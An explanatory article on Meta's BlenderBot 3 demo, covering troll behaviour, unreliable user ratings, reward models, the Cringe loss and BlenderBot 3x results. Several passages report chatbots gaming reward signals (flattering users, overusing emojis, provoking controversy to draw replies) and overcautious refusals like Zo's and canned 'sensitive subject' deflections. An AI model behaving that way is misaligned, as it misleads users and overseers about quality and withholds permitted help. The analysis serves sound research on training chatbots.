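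The pledge not to provoke the bot also conflicted somewhat with the purpose of the demo. Meta wanted to learn how the bot behaved with all kinds of people, including those with bad intentions, and users who kept the pledge would have contributed nothing to that part of the research. The pledge did let Meta's spokesperson tell the BBC that users had agreed not to trigger offensive statements, though asking a chatbot who won an election would hardly break that agreement.

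Meta didn't withdraw the bot. The demo was still collecting conversations after 17 November 2022, more than three months after it opened.

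## What did people say to BlenderBot 3, and how good was their feedback?

When Meta published its results on BlenderBot 3x in June 2023, it also released more than 353,000 conversations from BlenderBot 3 users who had agreed to share them. The collection contains about 6.2 million messages and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues used only the 227,637 conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022 for their analysis and training experiments.

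Those weeks were probably not equally busy. Meta already had 70,000 conversations by the fourth day, so conversations from those first days may make up as much as 31% of the analysed set, or less if many early users refused to share theirs.

### The 5% rule

Xu and colleagues couldn't ask users what they had intended, so they used the demo's safety classifier to separate hostile conversations from ordinary ones. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. By this measure, 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial. In their summary, they report that about 30% of participants behaved this way, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because one person could have had several conversations.

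The rule is stricter for short conversations. A conversation of average length, about 23 messages, needs two flagged messages to count as adversarial, because one is only 4% of the total, but a conversation of 12 messages needs just one. Someone who asked one crude question and left could end up in the same group as someone who sent slurs for an hour.

Xu and colleagues call the split "relatively arbitrary" and tried two other thresholds. With a 2% threshold, 42% of the conversations were adversarial, and with 1%, 47% were. The two groups still differed clearly in quality, but the share of adversarial conversations depends too much on the threshold to show how many users were trolls.

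The classifier was also unreliable on these conversations. Its F1 score for finding unsafe messages was 0.51, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 on older datasets. Part of the reason is that it had already blocked the bot replies it recognised as unsafe, so the unsafe replies left in the data were those it had missed. It had also never been trained on conversations from the demo. A user who was cruel in polite language may well have counted as standard.

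### Were people worse than the bot?

Crowdworkers judged about 13,000 messages from both sides. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided.

| Crowdworkers' verdict | People, standard | Bot, standard | People, adversarial | Bot, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75.4% | 85.5% | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Inappropriate | 4.8% | 0.59% | 23.0% | 2.4% |
| Ignored the last message | 9.1% | 5.8% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
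| Nonsensical | 4.8% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 7.6% |

The bot scored higher than the people in both groups, but this doesn't make it better at conversation, because the crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response to the one before, which is what the bot was designed to produce. A user bored by a question about her hobbies could reasonably ignore it and ask about something else. Ignoring the previous message was the most common fault in people's messages, slightly ahead of being inappropriate.

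People were much ruder than the bot, even in standard conversations. The bot was inappropriate about four times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to users goading it or being toxic themselves. But most conversations were standard, so they still contained more than a third of its inappropriate replies, roughly 12,000, sent to people who had mostly done nothing to provoke them.

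### Why so few people rated replies

About 31% of users rated at least one of the bot's replies, but they rated only about 4% of all its messages. Thumbs up and thumbs down were almost equally common.

One reason is that rating a reply interrupts the conversation. For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023), 40 paid participants chatted with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes, then answered a questionnaire and an interviewer's questions. On average, they rated their willingness to give feedback at about 4 on a 5-point scale. But one said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and added that they would evaluate the bot only afterwards. If this is common, the most absorbing conversations get the fewest ratings. Behrooz and colleagues suggest asking for ratings when the topic changes or the user seems less engaged.

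Users flagged at most about 4% of BlenderBot 3's inappropriate replies. They flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate, or 0.10% of the total, but crowdworkers thought almost half of those were good. Crowdworkers found that 1.1% of the bot's messages, or about 30,000, were inappropriate.

Users flagged replies as inappropriate at nearly the same rate in adversarial and standard conversations, even though the bot misbehaved four times as often in the adversarial ones. People who goad a bot into an insult presumably don't report it. The low complaint rates that Meta announced in launch week were therefore a poor measure of how often the bot was offensive.

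### What raw ratings would teach

To check the ratings, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of the rated messages, and all of those flagged inappropriate.

| User's rating | Messages | Good according to crowdworkers | In standard conversations | In adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
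| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Other complaint | 5,195 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

If a developer trained a chatbot on these ratings without checking them, the thumbs up would give it 51,338 examples to imitate, about 5,300 of which the crowdworkers would call bad. The four kinds of complaint would give it 55,798 examples to avoid, but the crowdworkers would call about 27,200 of those, almost half, good. If the developer used only the messages flagged inappropriate, hoping to make the bot safer, 1,040 of the 2,272 would be good replies, and the bot might learn to avoid harmless subjects, as Zo did.

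The complaints are still useful for finding bad replies. Crowdworkers judged 17.5% of the unrated messages bad, compared with 51% of the messages that drew a complaint. To find 100 bad replies, a paid reviewer would need to read about 570 unrated messages but only about 195 with complaints, or about 160 if all of them were flagged as off topic. Developers can get much more from the ratings by using them to choose which messages to check.

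A thumbs up was less informative than a thumbs down, because most of BlenderBot 3's replies were good anyway. In adversarial conversations, liked replies were good only about four percentage points more often than unrated ones.

The lack of a rating also doesn't mean that a user approved of a reply. If the crowdworkers' sample is representative, users left about 460,000 bad replies unrated and complained about fewer than 30,000.

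### Trolling or a difference of opinion?

Trolls could have caused some of this disagreement by flagging good replies. If they caused most of it, crowdworkers should have disagreed with complaints much more often in adversarial conversations. They disagreed only slightly more often when a reply was flagged as inappropriate, and less often for the other three kinds of complaint. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations may be genuine.

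This comparison could miss some trolls, because the 5% rule is based on toxic language, not false ratings. A troll who chats politely and flags every good answer would count as a standard user. But Xu and colleagues also tried removing users whose ratings often contradicted a model's predictions, which improved their reward model's accuracy by little more than one point. If trolls had caused most of the disagreement, removing them should have helped more, although such a filter can't do much about people who rate only one or two replies.

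Honest differences of judgement probably explain more of the disagreement. If the bot wrongly tells a user that her town's library opens on Sundays, she may recognize the error and choose "nonsensical or incorrect", while a crowdworker in another state sees a helpful answer. This would explain why crowdworkers agreed with "off topic" more often than with "nonsensical", since they could usually tell from the conversation whether a reply was off topic but not whether it was true.

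More recent evidence supports the idea that users notice things other judges miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 500 difficult questions with good answers and had a language model add errors to the answers, such as naming the wrong software library. Two models then revised each faulty answer, once with simulated user feedback about the error and once without it. The smaller model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without. The larger model, which had also added the errors, fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without.

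The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer 80.9% of the time for the smaller model, but only 54.6% for the larger one. On complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. Those two figures are less reliable, because the test of whether a revision had resolved the complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators. The judge was a language model, so these experiments don't show how often BlenderBot's crowdworkers made the same mistake.

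Sincere feedback can also apply only to the user who gives it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A chatbot that learned from this complaint would give vegan recipes to people who wanted bacon. A model that sorted complaints from real conversations classified only 47.9% of them as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. This fits the view in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) that such feedback helps developers understand users but is noisy as training material.

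Even ratings that reflect most users' tastes can teach a chatbot the wrong thing. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages from Meta AI, Meta's later assistant. The model sometimes penalised the assistant for rightly refusing a request, since people rarely send a heart to a refusal. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so they used a separate reward for safety. When they gave the hearts too much weight, the chatbot learned to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

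How a developer should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Discarding a troll's complaint improves the data, but the complaint about the library is worth keeping because it contains a correction that the crowdworkers couldn't have supplied.

### Before and after the headlines

Before the launch, Meta tested the bot on a small number of people it had recruited with an advertisement. According to Xu and colleagues, these testers had far fewer adversarial conversations than later users, triggered the safety classifier less often, and talked much less about divisive politics and Meta. After the launch, many conversations were about political disputes, Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg.

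The news coverage is a plausible explanation. Someone who has just read that a chatbot called its owner creepy is likely to visit the site and ask about him, whereas someone who clicks on an advertisement for a chatbot may just want to chat. If so, a quiet trial would be a poor guide to how people behave after a launch that makes the news. Conversations from launch week would also be a poor guide to ordinary use, and up to 31% of the analysed set came from the first four days.

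Xu and colleagues give no figures for the trial, however, and the other early evidence is mixed. Ju and colleagues published their study of trolls in the month of the launch, so their conversations came from either the trial or the first days after the launch. Crowdworkers rated 31% of the human messages as poor and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, so about 13% of all human messages were rude or inappropriate. Over the 15 weeks, the figure was 10.3%. If the 13% comes from launch week, it fits the idea that publicity attracted abuse which later declined. If it comes from the trial, those users behaved no better than later ones.

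A better test would be to record whether each visitor came from an advertisement or a news article, and compare the two groups in the same week. Both groups would then be using the same bot, so any difference would come from who they were or what they had read.

Page design may also have affected how people behaved. In the LIGHT game, players had a character to play and earned points for playing it well, and most behaved well. BlenderBot's visitors saw an empty chat box and a warning that the bot might be offensive, which some may have taken as a challenge.

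Xu and colleagues also suggest that giving the bot a friendly face encourages friendly conversations. Behrooz and colleagues tested a simple drawn face by showing it to half of their 40 participants. Those who saw it rated the bot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 without the face, and found the bot somewhat more engaging. But the two groups rated its friendliness almost the same, and Behrooz and colleagues didn't report how participants treated the bot. Participants were also paid $100 to talk to it while a researcher listened, so the study can't show whether a face would have made people who came to insult Zuckerberg more polite.

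## How was BlenderBot 3x trained, and how much did it improve?

BlenderBot 3's users rated only about 4% of its messages, and crowdworkers disagreed with almost half of the users' complaints. Before Xu and colleagues could train BlenderBot 3x on the conversations, they had to decide which of the bot's 2.8 million messages were good. They trained a reward model on the existing judgements and used it to label the rest. They then retrained the chatbot on the whole batch to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The retrained chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model labelled those as well, and the researchers trained the chatbot again on the larger batch.

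### What the public's ratings were worth

Xu and colleagues could train the reward model on 94,428 ratings by organic users and on crowdworkers' verdicts on 22,928 messages, each judged by about three crowdworkers. They tried several combinations of the two and tested each version on messages about which three crowdworkers agreed. They also tested whether each version could tell safe messages from unsafe ones in an older public dataset.

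| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Organic feedback | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Organic feedback after filtering users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' verdicts | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' verdicts and filtered organic feedback | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' verdicts, organic feedback and older safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

On their project page, Xu and colleagues say their techniques avoid learning from people who try to trick the bot, but the direct evidence for the user-level filter is a gain of 1.3 points in the reward model's accuracy. They didn't train one chatbot with the filter and another without it, so the filter's effect on the bot's replies is unknown.

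Each paid label was far more valuable than a free one. About 80,000 organic ratings from the public gave an accuracy of 80.7% without any paid labels, while crowdworkers' verdicts on just 1,931 messages gave 82.5% without any organic ratings. One verdict was therefore worth more than 40 organic ratings. Each verdict combined several crowdworkers' judgements, so a single judgement was worth about 14. Adding the organic ratings to the 1,931 verdicts raised the accuracy to 83.8%, but once the researchers had about 7,700 verdicts, adding them changed it by half a percentage point at most.

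This test favours the crowdworkers, however, because their judgments were also used as the correct answers. A user's justified complaint counts as an error if three crowdworkers believed the bot. Excluding messages on which crowdworkers disagreed also removes many of the difficult cases. The organic ratings were probably more useful than these figures suggest, though the experiment can't show how much more.

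The crowdworkers also depended on the public, because the messages they judged came from the public demo. Meta could have done without most of the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it still needed their conversations.

Adding organic feedback to the crowdworkers' verdicts made the reward model slightly worse at recognising unsafe messages, probably because people who goad a bot into an insult rarely report it. Adding the safety datasets as well made the model better at this than it had been with the crowdworkers' verdicts alone, but slightly lowered its overall accuracy. The researchers used this last version to train the chatbot. They don't make clear whether they filtered the organic feedback used to train this reward model.

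### How the Cringe loss works

A chatbot can learn from a good reply by imitating it. A bad reply is harder to use because its label doesn't show what the bot should have written instead. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses the model itself to generate an alternative for each word of a bad reply. Training then lowers the bad word's score and raises the alternative's.

The complete loss has one part for good replies and one for bad replies:

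L = L(good) + α × L(bad)

The first part is the usual −log P(word), which makes each word of a good reply more likely. The number α sets how much the bad replies count. For each word of a bad reply, the second part is:

L(bad) = −log [e^s⁺ ÷ (e^s⁺ + e^s⁻)] = log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

Here s⁻ is the model's score for the bad word and s⁺ is its score for the alternative. The model scores every possible next word, then converts the scores into probabilities. The method picks the alternative at random from the model's five highest-scoring words, excluding the bad one, with likelier words picked more often.

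Suppose a user asks what to feed her cat and the bot answers "Cats love chocolate", though chocolate is poisonous to cats. For simplicity, the model here can choose from only three words after "Cats love", with invented scores of 3 for "chocolate" and 2 for "fish". The method picks "fish" as the alternative. The loss is log(1 + e^(3 − 2)), or about 1.31, and its slope is 0.73. With a step size of 1, the example lowers the score for "chocolate" by 0.73 and raises the score for "fish" by the same amount.

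| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 3.00 | 67% | 2.27 | 35% |
| fish | 2.00 | 24% | 2.73 | 55% |
| chicken | 1.00 | 9% | 1.00 | 10% |

The loss is now 0.49. Real training changes the weights rather than the scores directly, and in much smaller steps. It also slows down as the loss falls. If "chocolate" scored four points less than "fish", the loss would be only 0.02, and training would hardly change either word's score.

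An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the bad word without controlling which words replace it, so a rare or senseless word can become more likely. The Cringe loss instead favours a word that the model was already likely to produce. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that this only helps if the model's other likely words are reasonable. If the alternative to "chocolate" were "onions", which also poison cats, training would make the bot recommend onions.

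The method also penalises the harmless words "Cats" and "love", and like Director it relies on the good replies to correct this. But a developer can use the Cringe loss on an existing model without changing its structure, whereas Director needs an extra output.

Adolphs and colleagues first tested the Cringe loss on a small version of the first BlenderBot. A safety classifier rated 59.4% of the original model's replies to users' toxic messages as safe. Unlikelihood training raised this share to 86.7% and one round of Cringe training to 94.5%. After a second round of Cringe training, in which the classifier labelled the model's new replies, the share was 99.9%.

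That result is less impressive than it looks, because the same classifier labelled the training examples and scored the test. But the researchers also checked the replies with Google's Perspective, which was not used in training. It rated 99.9% of them safe, compared with 77.2% of the original model's replies, so the improvement was not limited to one classifier.

The advantage was smaller in ordinary conversation. The researchers compared BlenderBot 2's replies with replies written by people and scored how many words they shared on a scale from 0 to 100. Cringe training raised the score from 14.9 to 17.8, while unlikelihood training raised it to 17.5. A second round of Cringe training made no difference on average, and it lowered the score from 18.4 to 17.8 on subjects the model hadn't seen in training.

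### Trying the ingredients on a smaller model

Retraining a model with 175 billion weights is expensive, so Xu and colleagues first compared methods on a 3-billion-weight version of BlenderBot 3. They used the reward model to score the replies each method produced, and measured how much those replies overlapped with ones written by members of their laboratory.

| Training added to BlenderBot 3 | Reward model's score | Word overlap |
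|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Public datasets of conversations | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All users' messages, to imitate | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the bot's messages, to imitate | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Users' thumbs up and down | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained only on organic feedback | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from the full reward model, good replies only | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Labels from the full reward model, good and bad replies | 90.4% | 17.5 |

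The versions that learned from the demo also trained on the public datasets. Training on the public datasets alone brought no improvement, even though they also contained good and bad examples. The researchers suspect that the conversations in those datasets were too different from the ones in the demo.

Training the bot to imitate its users made it worse. Crowdworkers had judged about a third of the users' messages to be bad, and the test was based on what a bot should say rather than what users had said.

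Training the chatbot directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was only slightly better than not using them, and the word overlap fell. A reward model trained only on the same ratings worked much better. It could label every message the bot had sent, including the great majority that nobody had rated, and replace a rating that conflicted with most of the others. Using these labels raised the chatbot's score to 89.5%.

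This qualifies the earlier finding about paid labels. By the reward model's score, organic feedback alone gave 6.2 of the 7.1 points that the chatbot gained with the full reward model, but it gave only about a quarter of the gain in word overlap. Adding the bad replies through the Cringe loss raised the score by just 0.1 points, from 90.3% to 90.4%, but accounted for most of the improvement in overlap.

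The researchers then had the improved chatbot write new replies, labelled them with the reward model, and trained the chatbot again. Xu and colleagues give two scores for this second round, 94.5% in their table and 90.4% in their text. They give the same word overlap, 17.8, in both places. Since 90.4% was also the first round's score, they may have repeated it in the text by mistake. If the text is right, the second round didn't improve the score.

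A bigger problem is that the same reward model labelled the training examples and scored the results. A chatbot can raise its score by learning which replies the reward model rates highly, whether or not people like them. Word overlap doesn't have this weakness, and it mostly rose too, which is some reassurance, but it is a crude measure. "I made a curry" and "Just pizza tonight" are equally good replies to a user who asks what the bot had for dinner, yet they have no words in common.

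Meta later found that a reward model's scores can be misleading. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model for users' conversations scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but a second reward model, for conversations with internal testers, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a public test, people given the new version engaged with it 2.9% less than people given the older one. The new version also used far too many emojis. The team now tries to keep the win rate on the first reward model below 65% and treats a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning.

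That limit doesn't apply directly to BlenderBot 3x's score, which came from a reward model rating single replies and wasn't a win rate. But the example shows why human evaluators need to check a jump from 83.3% to 94.5% on such a measure.

### A safety classifier that improved, mostly

Xu and colleagues also used the crowdworkers' judgments to retrain the safety classifier that had screened messages in the public demo. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe messages from the demo rose from 0.51 to 0.98. The comparison puts the old classifier at a disadvantage because it had already screened these conversations, but the improvement is still large.

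The score hardly changed on three of four older datasets, but it fell from 0.86 to 0.79 on the fourth, which crowdworkers had written specifically to fool a classifier. The researchers write that safety on the public datasets "remains unaffected", which overlooks this drop. The new version was better at spotting unsafe messages from BlenderBot's users, but worse at spotting one kind of deliberate evasion that a determined troll would try.

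### Teaching the chatbot when to change the subject

A chatbot that doesn't write unsafe replies is better than one that needs a classifier to block them, but training for general quality didn't produce such a chatbot. Xu and colleagues tested the 3-billion-weight versions in conversations that ranged from harmless to very hostile. In the most hostile group, the old classifier had flagged at least 5% of the messages, and the reward model had given the bot's original reply a low score. The researchers used the new classifier to label each version's reply as safe or unsafe.

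| Training | Reward model's score | Safe, harmless conversations | Safe, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| General quality | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| General quality and unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| General quality and one canned response | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| General quality and varied canned responses | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
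| General quality, varied responses and counterexamples | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

The version trained only for general quality was slightly less safe in hostile conversations than the original. Only about 1% of BlenderBot 3's messages were inappropriate, so a chatbot could score well with the reward model by fixing its other faults. The researchers also suspect that some replies labelled good were unsafe.

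Giving the model unsafe replies as bad examples made it incoherent without making it much safer. The Cringe loss taught the model what to avoid, but the model had too few examples of what to say instead when a user was abusive.

The researchers then replaced each unsafe reply with a canned response, such as "This seems to be a sensitive subject", followed by a suggestion to change the subject. This made the bot safe almost everywhere, but it also began to use the response in harmless conversations, and the reward model's score fell to 39.7%.

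Varying the canned response helped. The researchers inserted a name or topic from the conversation into one of several templates, so if the user had mentioned guns, the bot might say that talking about guns was sensitive in this context. They hoped the model would learn to connect particular subjects with danger. Finally, they added harmless conversations in which a canned response was the wrong answer, and used the Cringe loss to discourage it there. This version's replies were safe 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations, and it got the same reward-model score as the version trained only for quality.

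The 99.6% figure is circular in the same way as the reward model's score, because the new classifier had also chosen which of the bot's replies to replace. The circularity matters less here because a canned response is obviously inoffensive in most conversations.

The figures don't show how often BlenderBot 3x refused when it shouldn't have. Zo wouldn't talk to someone who said she got bullied for being Muslim. Telling her that Muslims are a sensitive subject would hardly be kinder, but the classifier would presumably still label that reply safe. The training data could encourage such replies, because the researchers inserted a canned response wherever the bot had said something unsafe, even if the user had done nothing wrong. The counterexamples should reduce this problem, but an average score can't show whether they helped people like those Zo had refused to talk to.

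### Results with the full-size model

To train BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues returned to the 175-billion-weight model and did three rounds of Cringe training. They labelled the demo's messages with the reward model and the new safety classifier. They discarded replies labelled good if the user had written something unsafe in the conversation. After the first round, they added simple rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, obvious faults that the reward model was missing. They also began using only labels for which the reward model's confidence was above 80%.

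Crowdworkers compared the replies each version of the chatbot wrote for 213 demo conversations that had not been used to train the reward model. This comparison is the best evidence that the training worked, because the crowdworkers judged the replies without using the reward model.

| Crowdworkers' verdict | BlenderBot 3 | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
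| Good | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Ignored the last message | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%, a reduction of more than 60%. Even with only one reply per version from each conversation, chance would rarely produce such a large difference. The smaller changes between rounds could be partly luck, since each is only two to four percentage points.

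The reward model had not trained on any of the 213 conversations, but the researchers don't say whether the chatbot had. If it had, it would already have learned which of its old replies in them were bad. The researchers also didn't train a full-size version on good replies alone, so the 94.4% doesn't show how much the Cringe loss contributed.

According to the paper's abstract, BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses "in challenging situations". But the researchers considered all 213 conversations safe. The hostile conversations appear only in the experiments with the smaller model, and the description of the full-size model's training doesn't mention the varied canned responses. BlenderBot 3x may well have handled trolls better than its predecessor, but the 99.6% figure comes from the smaller model.

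### What the public thought

Xu and colleagues also put BlenderBot 3x on the public site and compared its ratings with those of BlenderBot 3. Users gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of the new model's messages, compared with 2.12% of the older model's. They gave a thumbs down to 1.40% of the new model's messages, compared with 1.63% of the older model's. These figures come from 957 conversations in total.

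The percentages are small, so each rests on few ratings. Earlier conversations contained about 12 bot messages each. If these conversations were as long and were split equally between the two bots, users liked about 120 of the old model's messages and 200 of the new one's. That difference is clear unless a few enthusiastic users gave many of the likes. Users would have disliked about 95 of the old model's messages and 80 of the new one's, a difference small enough to be chance. Complaints about inappropriate messages fell from 0.15% to 0.07%, or from about nine to four.

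Users also disagreed with the crowdworkers about what had improved. Both groups found that the new model went off topic less often. The crowdworkers also found it less nonsensical and less repetitive, but users complained about both faults more often than before. Perhaps repetition annoys only someone who has been chatting for a while, and a crowdworker who judges a single reply doesn't notice it. There were so few complaints, though, that the difference could also be chance.

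This comparison probably understates how much less offensive BlenderBot 3x was than the bot Meta released in August 2022, because both models used the new safety classifier. The researchers don't say whether they assigned visitors to the two models at random. If they didn't, part of the difference could come from who visited while each model was online.

When Meta later trained its assistant on heart reactions, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to different versions and tested each version on at least a million prompts. The version trained most heavily to earn hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 16%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. More likes therefore don't prove that a chatbot has improved. For BlenderBot 3x, the crowdworkers' judgments agree with the likes, which makes both more convincing.

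### After OPT-175B

BlenderBot 3x used the same base model as BlenderBot 3, OPT-175B, so that any difference would come from the new training. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama, which Meta had released since then, in the same way as the original BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers rated 75.8% of the 65-billion-parameter Llama's replies as good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. The researchers think this is partly because OPT's training text included Reddit discussions, while Llama's contained less dialogue. They didn't train Llama on the demo's conversations, which might have improved it as much as they improved OPT, or more.

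OPT has since fallen far behind newer models. *OPT 175B*, a listing of benchmark results, reports that it scored 43.9% on a set of difficult school science questions. According to Nie and colleagues, a Llama 3 model with only 8 billion weights scores 83.4% on the same set, though the two tests may have used different instructions. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that OPT models with up to 30 billion weights scored 19% to 20% on multiple-choice mathematics questions, where guessing would give 25%.

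Much of BlenderBot 3x's improvement came from staying on topic and responding to the last message. Current models rarely fail at either, so the same training would have less to fix. They also have less room to improve, since a chatbot whose replies are already 98% good can't gain nine points as BlenderBot 3x did.

Jason Weston, one of the researchers behind BlenderBot 3x, wrote in the abstract of a 2023 talk that continued use of its training techniques could bring further gains. He was right about the general approach. Nie and colleagues started from a much stronger model, Llama 3.1, and repeatedly collected conversations, trained reward models and retrained the chatbot. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public increased use of the chatbot. This measures use rather than quality, but it shows that the cycle could still change a modern chatbot as its developers wanted.

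The Cringe loss needed an update because most developers had begun to ask people which of two replies was better instead of whether one reply was good. The original loss treats the losing reply as bad even if it was nearly as good as the winner. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed it so that a pair has little effect on training once the model is much more likely to produce the winner than the loser. They had a language model compare the trained models' answers with an OpenAI model's. Training with the original loss gave a win rate of 47.7%, compared with 54.7% for the new loss and 50.2% for DPO, a popular method that also learns from pairs.

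Developers also still pay for labels. Nie and colleagues had millions of users, but used trained annotators' preferences as their main reward. They found it unsafe to optimise a chatbot directly for predicted thumbs up from users. People often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the bot was thanking them or wishing them good night, and seldom when it asked a useful clarifying question. A chatbot trained hard for thumbs up would learn to flatter people and ask them fewer questions, so the team used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

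## Can a chatbot learn from ordinary replies, without ratings?

BlenderBot 3's users seldom rated its messages, but they replied to most of them. Learning from those replies would give a developer far more data without interrupting users to ask for ratings or comments. The simplest way is to imitate what people say, which worked well in LIGHT, Facebook's fantasy game.

### Learning from players

LIGHT gives the player and the bot each a character and puts them in the same place. After each has spoken six times, the player can move to a new place, wait for a new partner, switch to different characters or stop. Shuster and colleagues collected 41,131 of these short dialogues as training data, with about 231,000 lines written by 13,188 players.

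The team paid for advertisements to attract players, but didn't pay the players. Each line cost about a fifth as much as one from crowdworkers, and was also more useful for training. The researchers tested this by having models pick a player's actual next line from 20 candidates. A model trained on all the crowdworkers' dialogues was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 83.6% for one trained on the same amount of dialogue from the game. Reaching 80.6% cost over eight times as much with crowdworkers as with players. The test favours the game's data because the test lines also came from players, but players were the people the bot had to talk to.

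Over two rounds of retraining, accuracy on players' lines rose from 81.6% to 87.6%. Players' behaviour changed less; they went on to another dialogue 1.3 percentage points more often (±0.7) when the model had trained on game data. A model seven times larger made fewer mistakes, but players continued 3.2 percentage points less often with it. Crowdworkers called its lines repetitive or boring more than twice as often as the smaller model's.

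The game encouraged good input by scoring every line a player wrote. A model ranked the line against existing ones by how well it fitted the character and the conversation. Every line earned at least one star, and a line in the top 100 earned four. Stars counted towards a leaderboard and badges. Dialogues with more stars were better training data, although the researchers had also chosen the test dialogues partly for their high scores. Dropping the lowest-scoring, unfinished dialogues reduced accuracy from 87.1% to 86.7%, so even those were worth keeping.

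Someone who types random obscenities presumably gets few stars, so the scoring is an easy way to discourage trolls. But it also rewards lines the model would already predict, so an original line may score badly.

Role-play also makes some hostile lines acceptable. A thief in the game can threaten to steal your money, which would be alarming from a digital assistant. Players talked less about crops than the crowdworkers had, and used "stab" 8.5 times as often but also "hug" 3.7 times as often.

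### Why an assistant can't copy its users

Imitation suits LIGHT because the player and the bot do the same job, whereas an assistant and its users do different jobs. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a spreadsheet formula never writes the corrected formula herself, so her messages contain no answer for it to copy.

BlenderBot 3 was meant to chat with people as an equal, but many visitors came to test or insult it, and imitating them made it worse.

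Training a chatbot to copy the assistant's side of the conversation creates a different problem, which is that the new model learns to write like the old one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on GPT models' replies in real conversations. Some of those GPT models were older and weaker than Qwen. Qwen's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

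A developer can avoid both problems by using the next message only as evidence of whether the previous reply was good.

### Longer, happier or angrier

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried learning from users' ordinary replies in the conversations Meta had released from BlenderBot 3. They counted the bot's reply as good if the user answered it, or if the answer was long, positive or joyful. A bot can't see the user's answer before it replies, so they trained a classifier to predict these reactions from the conversation and the proposed reply. A small version of BlenderBot 3 then wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier picked one.

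Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the ordinary model's. The second column below gives the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. The researchers used a language model to judge the other qualities, and its judgments matched their own more than 90% of the time.

| Predicted reaction | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
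|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

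Choosing replies that people were likely to answer did not improve the bot, and it produced the most controversy. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot was provoking users into responding. This is plausible because many of BlenderBot's visitors came for an argument, and people who are arguing keep replying. Choosing replies likely to get long answers produced the most popular replies, but more of them were unfriendly. Choosing replies likely to get joyful answers worked nearly as well and halved the controversial replies.

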